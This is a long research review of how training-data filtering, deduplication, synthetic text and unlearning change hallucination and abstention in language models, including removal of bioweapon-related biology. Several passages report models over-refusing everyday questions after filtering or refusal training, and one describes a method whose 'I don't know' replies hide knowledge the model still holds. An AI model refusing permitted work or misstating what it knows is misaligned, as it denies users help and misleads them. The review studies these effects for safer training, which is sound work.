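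In genetics, about 8% of the documents relevant to the answer contradicted it. A model that answered in proportion to these documents would be wrong about 8% of the time, and one that always gave the more frequent answer would be right, so deleting false documents can't help much with questions like these. But few people publish web pages disputing the basics of genetics, and Mohri and colleagues chose subjects with rare keywords to make the search easier. The share of false documents could be much higher for health myths or rumours about celebrities. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl contains conspiracy theories, and that models trained on all of it probably learn some inaccuracies.

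The most harmful false documents look just like good ones, so a quality classifier will let them through. To remove them, a developer needs something to check them against. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a language model report from the Russian search company Yandex, gives an example from law, where a page can be accurate when written and false a year later. Yandex excluded acts that were no longer in force, checked citations in the synthetic text it generated from legal documents, and removed incorrect references. Training on the resulting legal collection raised the score on an expert law test by 5 percentage points in a small run. That figure covers all the new legal text, so it doesn't measure the effect of the removals alone.

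Deleting documents also can't teach a model that a claim is false. *PretrainRL* (2026) teaches this using the wrong answers that a pretrained model most often gives to a type of question. For each question, it draws five of the 20 most common wrong answers and trains the model to prefer the correct answer to each. This targets the model's actual mistakes, whether they came from false documents or from guessing, but it requires questions with known answers.

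### True facts that filters remove

Yandex investigated how many useful pages its own filters had discarded. It took questions from a factual benchmark, searched the web for pages that helped to answer them, and confirmed in training experiments that adding these pages raised the model's score. Only 35% of the pages were already in the final training corpus. Another 24% had been collected but filtered out, and 41% had never been collected. The filters had therefore removed about two-fifths of the useful pages that reached them.

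Part of the loss came from the size of the classifier. Yandex trained two, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same labels. They did about equally well on the usual classification metrics but ranked documents differently. Adding the documents that the larger classifier scored highest gave the most consistent gains, so the smaller one must have been rejecting valuable text. Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU hours. Yandex instead used lightweight filters to discard only the clearly irrelevant pages, then ran the larger classifier on the remaining 5% or so of the corpus. This kept about 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the computation.

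Yandex dropped an early classifier for mathematical pages because it missed too many useful documents, even though nearly everything it selected was good. A developer who checks only the documents that pass a filter would not notice this problem and would need to sample the rejected ones to find it.

Rare facts are the hardest for models to learn, even before any filtering. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compares 16 models and finds that factual recall rises with model size and with the number of scholarly publications on a topic. The researchers could not see the training data, so they used the publication count as a proxy for how often a topic appeared in it. The study is also correlational, and larger models tend to have better training data. Still, it suggests that filtering does the most harm when it removes documents on topics the corpus rarely covers.

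If a filter removes the only source of a fact, the model can either guess or abstain when asked about it. Yandex measured its models' accuracy but not how many of their other responses were wrong guesses and how many were abstentions, so its experiments show that knowledge was lost but not how many false statements resulted.

### Copies, repetition and rewriting

Developers remove duplicates mainly to save computation and to stop models from reproducing their training data verbatim. According to *Merlin* (2026), exact duplicates made up 6.7% of C4, a widely used web corpus, and 18.6% of RealNews, a collection of news articles. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing repeated passages reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold. Earlier work reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025) found that careful deduplication often improves a model overall and that too much repetition harms it, but also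 that models do better on knowledge tests about entities that appear often in their data.

Repeating even a small part of the training data can make a model worse at predicting new text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled study by Hernandez and colleagues that found this effect, though the damage did not simply grow with the number of repeats. Prediction error on new text, verbatim memorisation, knowledge-test scores and hallucination rate are different measures, and a change that improves one may not improve the others.

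Miao and Kearns measured hallucination, and they present their results as a challenge to removing every duplicate. In one experiment, repeating a few examples late in fine-tuning reduced a small model's false statements. The training data were synthetic biographies with seven attributes, such as birth date, home town and employer, and the researchers picked the repeated examples at random.

An experiment with their simpler bigram models helps explain the effect. Giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 film facts halved the share of false statements in some cases. The extra weight made those facts more frequent than the rest, so the model generated them more often and less of its output consisted of uncertain combinations. Giving extra weight to all 5,000 had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same.

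The result may not fully carry over to chatbots, because Miao and Kearns counted false statements in text that the models generated freely. In free generation, a model can avoid mistakes by returning to the facts it has learned best. It can't do this when a user asks about a particular person, and the repetition did not make the model more accurate on direct questions. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may become prone to bringing up the repeated facts. They suspect that repeating singletons, rather than random examples, would work better, but they did not test this. They also did not try repetition in pretraining.

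Rewriting a fact in different words is an alternative to copying it. Yandex took encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a factual test and trained models on different presentations of the same pages. In one rewrite, a guide on a riverboat tells tourists that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703, and in another the same fact appears in the style of an old chronicle. Plain repetition of the original pages gave a score of 59.5%, and the other versions changed it as follows:

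| Training text | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | +0.1 |
| Rewrites only | +2.3 |
| Repeated pages with questions and answers | +3.2 |
| Repeated pages with rewrites | +4.6 |
| Repeated pages with both | +6.9 |

The combination worked best, which fits the idea that a fact must appear both often and in varied forms for a model to learn it. But the gains shrank when Yandex put its factual pages and rewrites into a much larger corpus, and longer training runs sometimes scored lower on factual questions than shorter ones. Yandex attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the text. Adding enough other text can thus make a fact harder to learn even if the developer keeps every mention of it. More passes through the data did not solve the problem. Rewriting about 30% of a broader collection of factual web pages raised the score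 on a harder test by about 3 points.

Counting how often a fact appears in a real corpus is difficult, and counting words is a poor substitute, because a phrase can be common in a corpus where the fact in question is rare. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, indexed the 1.3-trillion-token corpus behind the open RedPajama models. They tested whether the frequency of the wording in a question or an answer predicted hallucination, which they defined as failing to match a reference answer. The models hallucinated somewhat less on general-knowledge questions with more common wording. The frequency of a question's wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability that the model gave to its own answer was a better predictor. Answers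 with very common wording were often wrong, apparently because the models had fallen back on stock phrases.

### Models trained on curated and synthetic text

Some developers go beyond selecting documents and have language models write much of the training text. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known early example. While developing Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter test model on synthetic text alone and compared it with an earlier Phi model that had also learned from ordinary web pages. The test model scored higher on most benchmarks, including by 12.1 points on one coding test, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. A second version, with rewritten web pages as half of its training text, scored 7.7 points lower on TriviaQA than the earlier Phi model.

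Abdin and colleagues also report that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more, but they give no rate. They used filtered web text for 15% of Phi-4's training and rewritten web text for another 15%, partly to improve the model's knowledge. In a smaller trial, a mixture with more web text had scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than the mixture they chose, but lower in coding and mathematics.

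The finished model scored only 3.0 on SimpleQA, compared with 7.6 for its predecessor. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that it gave more false answers. The scoring gives credit for correct answers, so a model's score also falls when it abstains more, and Microsoft had included examples meant to reduce hallucination in Phi-4's later training. Without separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions, it is unclear which replaced the missing correct answers.

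OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also leaves unclear whether the choice of training data contributed to hallucination. OpenAI trained these open models on text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge. It attributes their hallucinations to their small size, which is plausible, but the card doesn't compare them with models of the same size trained on unfiltered data.

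*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias and several universities, provides much better evidence. The researchers generated about 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and trained several models only on this text. They then asked each model about 500 of the articles' subjects, split the answers into separate claims, and had another language model compare every claim with the corresponding Wikipedia article.

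| Model | Training text | Supported claims | Contradicted claims | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-600M (synthetic) | 158 billion tokens | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | about 36 trillion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| Baguettotron-MoE (synthetic) | 50 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 43.6% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | about 5.1 trillion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 59.9% |

At about 600 million parameters, the synthetic model made more supported claims and fewer contradicted ones than Qwen, with less than a hundredth of the training text. Among the larger models, Baguettotron-MoE made more supported claims and more contradicted ones than OLMoE, and about the same share of their checkable claims were true (82% and 83%). The test strongly favours the synthetic models because its questions cover the articles their training data was based on.

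The researchers therefore repeated the test with 600 articles that were not among their sources. Baguettotron-MoE abstained on 67% of them, up from 20% on subjects it had been trained on. When it answered, the share of checkable claims that were true fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, which was trained on far more web text, abstained on only 7%, and its share of true claims stayed at 81%. If both models made the same number of checkable claims per answer, Baguettotron-MoE would have made about 30% fewer false claims than OLMoE, but also about 73% fewer true ones.

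The high abstention rate came from the mix of training examples as well as the narrow choice of documents. In a fifth of the examples, the right response was to decline, correct the question or hedge. The researchers included these because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer everything. They also knew exactly which articles their models had learned from, unlike developers who train on the open web. Even so, well over a third of the checkable claims about unfamiliar subjects were false.

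Synthetic text can cause wrong answers even when all of it is true. Yandex trained a model on generated answers that gave people's ages with their dates of birth and, where relevant, death. When an example in the prompt mentioned that the poet Pushkin was born in 1799, the model answered a question about the poet Lermontov's age with his birth year, 1814. It also gave the number of eggs when asked how long crows incubate them, apparently because it had learned from an ambiguous question with similar wording. After Yandex rewrote the training answers in more varied styles and contexts, these mistakes no longer appeared in the examples it tested.

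### Strict selection or broad coverage

Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter pretraining data at all. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. They mainly measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections, one of them educational and one synthetic. They also ran some common benchmarks, but did not measure hallucination.

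On the smallest sample (670 million tokens), models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to reach that point. For a model with a billion parameters, training on unfiltered text overtook training on RefinedWeb-filtered text after about one pass through this sample. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, it took about ten passes.

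The researchers then deliberately added junk. Random strings of letters did little harm to the larger models. Documents with their words in random order even helped, although they outnumbered the normal text in several tests. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "France" and "Paris" belong together. This association can improve predictions without establishing a fact. For example, a shuffled sentence about two politicians and an election doesn't reveal who won. A model that predicts better could therefore also make more plausible false statements, and only a direct test could rule that out.

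The computation required also limits the practical use of the result. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They extrapolated this from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than that collection. They agree that filtering still matters when computation is scarce.

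Models' limited capacity is another reason to filter. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, show that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can store, it learns fewer of them than it has room for. The loss is larger when some facts appear far more often than others. They use the model's prediction error during training to reduce the number of facts and even out how often each appears. On a version of Wikipedia, this allowed a model with 110 million parameters to memorise 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset. They did not measure false answers, and the smaller model might still invent answers about facts the selection left out.

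Their advice to even out the frequencies serves a different goal from the method of Miao and Kearns, who lowered hallucination by making the frequencies more uneven. Evening them out helps a model know more facts, whereas Miao and Kearns's method makes it return more often to facts it already knows. A developer of a question-answering service should care more about how many facts the model knows, since users choose the questions.

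The findings on capacity and junk are compatible, because a large model has room for text that would crowd useful facts out of a small one. *It's All Training* cites work in which mixing seven parts junk with one part useful text reduced a model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Strict selection is therefore better for small models and for specialised models that can decline questions outside their field. The case for broad coverage is stronger for large general-purpose models, which can only decline or get wrong a question about a fact that the filter removed. Developers of these models still have good reason to remove meaningless text and documents they know to be false or out of date. They should be much more careful about removing factual pages that merely look untidy, and rewriting the rarer ones may help more than tightening the filter.

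None of these studies trained the same large model with a strict and a loose filter and counted wrong answers and abstentions separately. A developer can do this on a smaller scale by adapting Yandex's search for missing pages. The test needs questions whose answers appear only in documents that the strict filter rejects. The developer should not use those questions to tune the filter, just as Yandex did not use its test pages when building its corpus. The model trained with the strict filter will get fewer of the questions right, and the important result is how many of the lost answers become abstentions and how many become false statements.

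## Removing a subject before or after training

Developers sometimes want a model to lack knowledge of a subject, either to keep it from helping someone make a biological weapon or to remove facts about a person who objects to their use. They can filter the subject out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it, or use unlearning to train it out of a finished model. Either way, users can still ask about the subject, and the model may decline, make something up or produce gibberish. Much of the research on removal measures only how often the model still gives the right answer, not what it says the rest of the time.

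### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. They compared training on unfiltered data with training on data filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The filtering pipeline starts with a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, extracted key terms such as "pathogen" from 24,453 documents on the unwanted biology. A program then searched the pretraining data and flagged documents containing at least two of these terms, which were about 8% of the total. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, can then identify which flagged documents are really about the unwanted biology. Because the classifier processes only flagged documents, it used less than 1% of the computation used to train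 the model.

The researchers' strong filter deleted every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase of training, which uses more instructive and specialised text. Their weaker filter used the same pretraining data but applied the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The classifier thus cleared nearly half of the final-phase documents that the blocklist caught. Deleting these too is safer if the aim is to let nothing through, but it also removes harmless biology, much as general quality filters remove useful facts.

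The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They did much worse on a test of the biology that had been filtered out, and scored no better than chance on one version of it.

### What a chance-level score leaves open

Each question on the biology test, WMDP-Bio, has four possible answers, so a model with no relevant knowledge should get about 25% right. A score near 25% is good evidence that the knowledge is gone, but it doesn't show whether the model would output "I don't know" in a conversation.

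Suppose a model answering open questions says "I don't know" with probability *a* and otherwise picks one of four possible answers at random. Each answer has probability (1 − *a*)/4. A multiple-choice test compares only the four answers, so each gets a one-quarter share, whatever *a* is. A model that abstains 99% of the time and one that abstains 1% of the time both score 25%. Given 100 open questions, the first would answer about one, while the second would answer about 99 and get about 74 of them wrong.

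Scores above chance can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the prompt doesn't list the options. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length and takes the most probable. Both versions measure knowledge better than the original test, but neither allows the model to abstain.

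O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold conversations, and they measured the removed knowledge only with questions of this kind. Their results don't show whether a chatbot built on the filtered data would answer "I don't know". They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Making up answers looks more like a general tendency, because a model can learn to answer confidently from text on any subject. Deleting the documents on one subject would not remove that tendency.

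The filtered models could still use information given with a question. They did well on a separate test in which each question came with the abstract of a paper containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could give trusted users access to a database on the removed subject, so the model could consult it instead of relying on its memory.

### Filtering out medicine token by token

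Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked at free-form answers as well as multiple-choice scores. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve neighbouring knowledge, such as biology. They also compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. If an article on growing vegetables without soil mentions E. coli and salmonella in one sentence, a document filter must keep or delete the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the medical words.

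Rathi and Radford trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to mark each token as medical or not, then used the marks in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model doesn't see it.

Both methods became more effective as the models grew. With removal, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text so poorly that a model trained on unfiltered data could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. All the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other subjects did not drop, except slightly in biology after token filtering.

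The researchers then gave the largest models commonly searched health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the free-form answers. After token filtering, the answers were about four times less relevant and coherent than those of the unfiltered model. Correctness fell further, by a factor the paper gives as ten in one place and up to twenty in another. Some answers were obviously broken. One defined bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Others read normally but were false, including one that presented dry lips as a possible sign of cancer or heart disease.

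Because correctness fell further than coherence, a larger share of the readable answers was probably wrong. Rathi and Radford did not count how many of the bad answers were fabrications, malfunctions or abstentions, so their results don't give a hallucination rate. But the results show that a model that scores near chance on an exam can still produce fluent falsehoods about the missing subject.

They also tested whether training could replace these answers with refusals. They fine-tuned the models to decline health questions in one sentence and respond normally to everyday instructions, then tried new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday instructions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained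 on filtered documents over-refused severely, declining everyday instructions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing is easy after removal because the model only has to separate words it has learned from words it hasn't. This would fit what Anthropic found in Claude, where a familiar name switched off the model's default of declining to answer. A document filter leaves stray medical words in texts about other subjects, and loss masking lets the model read all the medical words, so in both cases the model may recognize the words without having learned most of the facts. That could explain why only removal improved the refusals, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

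Models trained on the filtered data could separate seen from unseen words, but they struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer who had filtered out both subjects would therefore find it hard to set different rules for them. The researchers reported only how often the models refused after this training, and did not check whether the remaining health answers had become more truthful.

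### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Companies may report little about how such filters affect false answers, as a recent commercial model shows. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish its weights so that anyone could run and modify it. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's predecessor had scored 33%.

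This removal was much milder than those in the experiments. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The filter may therefore have reduced the model's practice in hacking more than its background knowledge.

Moonshot accompanied the launch with a blog post instead of a technical report, and it doesn't appear to have published any measurement of false answers. The hacking score cannot substitute for one, because when the filtered model fails a task that the other version would have completed, it may output either a statement that it found no flaw or a description of a flaw that doesn't exist.

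### Three targets for unlearning

Developers have to choose a filter before pretraining, and retraining a large model for every later request would be very expensive. Unlearning avoids this by changing the finished model. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, distinguish three kinds of training, each with a different target:

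- **Suppression** makes the old answer less likely. For each passage *x* about the subject, training lowers log p(*x*), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the passage. Ordinary training raises it.
- **Refusal training** teaches the model to decline. For each question *q* about the subject, it raises log p(*r* | *q*), where *r* is a reply such as "I cannot provide information on that."
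- **Counterfactual tuning** teaches a false substitute. It raises log p(*ã* | *q*), where *ã* is an invented answer, or does the same with whole passages of invented facts.

Suppressing an answer doesn't determine what the model will output instead. Suppose a model, asked where an author was born, gives 90% of its probability to Brussels, the right answer. London gets 4%, Paris 3%, other cities 2% and "I don't know" 1%. If training eliminates Brussels and the other answers keep their proportions, London rises to 40%, Paris to 30%, other cities to 20% and "I don't know" to 10%. The model no longer outputs the birthplace, but nine in ten of its answers are now false. Actual training also changes the proportions among the other answers, so the result is less predictable.

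In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) applied several unlearning methods to a model that had learned facts about invented authors, including Evelyn Desmet, born in Brussels. They then asked each version of the model where Desmet was born. One produced the answer London. Two others, both trained by suppression, produced nonsense, including a phrase about "a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth". Another described Desmet as a Belgian author, which reveals much of the answer. Tan and colleagues' own method reduces the model's attention to the words that carry the fact, meaning the weight those words get when the model predicts the next token. The version trained with this method produced the answer "Nobody knows."

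They report a hallucination rate of zero for this method, rising to between 5% and 7% when they reworded the questions or added noise. The zero does not rule out garbled answers, because GPT-4, which graded the responses, counted one as a hallucination only if it was both coherent and false. When asked about another author's date of birth, the model began "Jaime was born on" and continued with garbled text, which would not count. "Nobody knows" is also a poor abstention because it falsely claims that the fact is unknown to everyone, while "I don't know" describes only the model's own ignorance.

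The same experiments show a problem with forget quality, a common measure of unlearning. It compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the unwanted data, which makes a perfectly filtered model the ideal. The method whose model wrongly gave London as Desmet's birthplace scored highest, at 0.89, while Tan and colleagues' method scored 0.17. They argue that this is the wrong standard where hallucinations matter, because a refusal or even silence is better than a false answer. Their objection is sound, because a model that has never read about Desmet but has learned to answer similar questions about other authors may well invent a birthplace, and an unlearning method can score highly by imitating it.

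### How trained falsehoods spread

Counterfactual tuning teaches the model a fluent replacement for each fact, which seems to prevent gibberish, but the replacement is itself a hallucination. Training a model to state falsehoods about one subject can also affect its answers on others, an effect Ye and colleagues call hallucination spillover.

To measure it, they created RWKU+, which extends an existing benchmark in which models have to forget 200 real public figures. They applied seven unlearning methods to two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and checked the models' accuracy on questions about the targets and on unrelated questions. They then tested the models on HaluEval, a general hallucination benchmark. In the table, "unrelated" is accuracy on the unrelated questions and "non-hall." is the HaluEval non-hallucination score, where higher is better.

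| Method | Target | Llama, unrelated | Llama, non-hall. | Mistral, unrelated | Mistral, non-hall. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 0.921 | 0.708 | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | Suppression | 0.793 | 0.657 | 0.584 | 0.772 |
| NPO | Suppression | 0.731 | 0.662 | 0.650 | 0.795 |
| RT | Refusal | 0.741 | 0.851 | 0.574 | 0.764 |
| DPO-Rej | Refusal | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.684 | 0.715 |
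| DPO-CF | Falsehood | 0.410 | 0.449 | 0.371 | 0.335 |
| CFT | Falsehood | 0.532 | 0.382 | 0.590 | 0.706 |
| AltPO | Falsehood | 0.528 | 0.454 | 0.455 | 0.566 |

Gradient ascent is the simplest form of suppression, and NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a more stable version of it. RT fine-tunes the model on refusals, while CFT fine-tunes it on false passages. The DPO methods and AltPO train the model to prefer the new response to the old one.

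On Llama, suppression lowered the non-hallucination score only slightly, from 0.708 to 0.662 with NPO. Counterfactual tuning with CFT lowered it to 0.382. Of the six results for methods that train falsehoods, five were at least 25 percentage points below the original model's score. The exception, CFT on Mistral, lost 11 points, but it also removed little of the targeted knowledge. Accuracy on the targets fell only from 0.799 to 0.651.

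Refusal training raised Llama's truthfulness score to 0.851 or even 0.918, but Ye and colleagues warn against reading this as greater truthfulness. The refusal-trained models also declined unrelated questions, and HaluEval's scoring may have rewarded them for it. In support of this warning, Llama lost a quarter of its correct answers to unrelated questions with DPO-Rej, the method that reached 0.918. Most of the loss was in knowledge that the researchers tested in question-and-answer form.

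Even by this generous measure, both refusal training methods lowered Mistral's non-hallucination score, to 0.764 and 0.715, and both did worse than either form of suppression. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that suppression and refusal training generally don't increase hallucination is too favourable to refusal training. DPO-Rej's 10-point loss on Mistral was close to CFT's, although DPO-Rej removed more of the targeted knowledge.

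Ye and colleagues' formal definition also does not isolate fabrication. They define spillover as a rise in the probability that the model's answer to an unrelated question differs from the correct one. An abstention also differs from the correct answer, so the definition would count it as a hallucination, while the benchmark seems to reward it.

Some of the apparent spillover could be lost knowledge, because counterfactual tuning (CFT) badly damaged the models in general. On Llama, CFT lowered accuracy by 39 points on unrelated questions and 30 points on the targets, while NPO lowered it by 19 points on unrelated questions and 57 on the targets. But lost knowledge doesn't seem to explain all of the spillover. On Mistral, CFT and gradient ascent left almost the same accuracy on unrelated questions (0.590 and 0.584), yet CFT's non-hallucination score was nearly 7 points lower. This suggests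 a learned habit of fabrication, but two small models are not enough to show how strong that habit is.

### Consistent and inconsistent lies

Part of the general damage came from contradictions among the invented facts. Developers usually need many false examples for each target and often generate them independently. One passage may then place the writer Stephen King's birth in Beijing and another in Tokyo. A program can also create less obvious contradictions, such as impossible family relationships when it changes the names of someone's father and grandfather separately.

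Ye and colleagues measured the effect using gradients. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which the example would change the model's parameters. If the gradients of two examples point in opposing directions, the changes partly cancel out, and training disturbs the model without teaching it much. Gradients opposed each other in fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages about the targets, but in nearly half of the pairs of invented passages.

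They then built a consistent set of falsehoods. A language model extracted each person's attributes, such as birthplace and education, and changed them together so that the new values fitted one another. It then wrote 500 passages about each person, and a program rejected any that departed from the invented profile. Almost no opposing gradients remained. Llama's accuracy on the targets fell to 0.376, compared with 0.488 after training on the inconsistent passages, while its accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed. Mixing in even 10% of the inconsistent passages eliminated this advantage.

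Making the lies consistent improved the unlearning but may not have removed the spillover. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, barely changed, and its score on TriviaQA fell from 0.475 to 0.441. Ye and colleagues did not report a HaluEval score for this version. They consider over-refusal easier to manage than a loss of factual reliability, because further training on unrelated questions can partly correct over-refusal, while restoring reliability usually takes far more effort.

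O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on falsehoods in addition to filtering. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the filtered models often scored higher on the biology test afterwards. False documents should not teach correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the test. They also suspect that the rewritten documents were too incoherent to instil a stable belief, because Claude wrote them one at a time. This explanation fits Ye and colleagues' findings about contradictory examples.

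### Fabricated, refused and incoherent answers

Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, counted the kinds of answers models give after unlearning. They used reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, so forgotten facts can appear in the reasoning even if the answer omits them. The models had learned facts about invented authors, and the researchers chose some of these authors for the models to forget. A judge model marked whether each answer revealed the forgotten information, then sorted the answers that did not into fabrications, coherent refusals and incoherent text.

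Maccoby and Wang report the three categories as shares of the answers that did not reveal the facts. For example, they give gradient ascent a hallucination rate of 94.7% when the model had to forget a tenth of the authors. Because 81% of all answers revealed the facts, fabrications made up only 18% of the total. The next table converts the published rates for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 into counts out of the 400 questions in this test.

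| Method | Revealed the fact | Fabricated | Refused | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 324 | 72 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient difference | 359 | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 308 | 85 | 3 | 4 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 334 | 26 | 28 | 12 |
| R²MU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 397 |
| REDaCT | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Gradient difference and the version with a KL penalty are gradient ascent with additional training meant to preserve the model's other abilities. When these suppression methods hid a fact, they nearly always replaced it with a fabrication. Training on "I don't know" produced more refusals, but the model still revealed the facts in 334 of its answers, and fewer than half of the 66 answers that hid them were refusals. R²MU made the model's output on this subject meaningless, so it hid everything and almost never fabricated, and would have scored well on a test that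 counted only leaks or only hallucinations.

REDaCT, the researchers' own method, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning for the forbidden information. When it finds some, the program cuts the reasoning off just before that sentence and inserts a learned vector, a list of numbers that the model processes like a word. The vector steers the model towards a refusal as it continues from there. If the classifier detects another leak, the program can repeat the process. In the test with 400 questions, one correction was always enough, and responses took 5.9% longer on average.

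Under this report's definitions, REDaCT is an output rule applied during generation. The model may reply that it doesn't know what inspired an author to write, although its parameters still contain the answer. This reply is a refusal worded as an abstention. The model avoids inventing a fact about the author, but a user may wrongly conclude that it never had the information.

The perfect result also came under favourable conditions. The researchers trained the classifier on reasoning about the same authors that the test covered. When they wrote new, indirect questions about these authors, the model still revealed nothing, but 1.6% of the answers in one test were fabrications and 7.1% in another were incoherent. They tried only the main model and one other of similar size. Invented biographies are also much easier to recognise than a broad subject such as virology.

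Together with the RWKU+ results, these counts are strong evidence against training a model to give substitute falsehoods. Suppression alone is also risky in a product that answers questions, because it teaches the model only what to avoid. A developer who wants refusals has to train them directly and then check that the model hasn't begun to refuse unrelated questions. If the subject is known before pretraining, Rathi and Radford's results favour token removal followed by refusal training. Nobody has yet compared that combination with the best unlearning methods by counting false answers.

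### Unlearning invented software packages

Developers can also aim unlearning at the hallucinations themselves. When language models write code, they sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices an invented name can publish a malicious package under it, and the next person who follows the model's recommendation will install it. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to suppress these names.

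Adaptive Unlearning has the model respond to programming requests and checks every package name against a copy of PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Training then makes invented names less likely and valid names more likely, while keeping the model's predictions for all other tokens close to the original model's. Because the model changes as it learns, the method repeatedly generates new responses. Once a request no longer produces invented names, or has been used for five rounds, the model rewords it so that it can't succeed just by memorising the original wording.

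On new variants of the requests, the share of invented package names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.75% to 6.13% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, but the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The larger model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, and Spracklen and colleagues suspect that its score fell because this design spread the training signal too thinly.

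Unlike the suppression in the earlier examples, this method also reinforces correct answers. For one request about web software, the probabilities of the invented names "wsgi" and "asgi" fell towards zero, while those of two valid packages, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose almost to certainty. The smaller model invented 12.42% of the names with suppression alone and 12.06% with reinforcement alone, so the low rate required both.

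These figures don't describe ordinary use. Spracklen and colleagues started from 20 requests chosen because the models invented many names in response, and the 40 test requests were rewordings of the same 20 tasks. The method also requires a complete list of valid answers and a way to mark exactly which tokens are false. Package names meet both conditions, but most factual claims don't, and Spracklen and colleagues treat errors spread over a whole clause as outside the method's scope. Even for packages, checking the registry shows only that a name exists, so a model that recommends a real package unsuited to the task would still count as correct.

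## Fine-tuning a model to answer only what it knows

A program can check package names against a registry, but it can't check most facts this way. A developer who wants a model to make fewer false statements must choose which answers to train on, when the model should say "I don't know", and how heavily to penalize wrong answers. The best choices depend on what the model already knows, so a dataset that suits one model can harm another.

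### Facts that are new to the model

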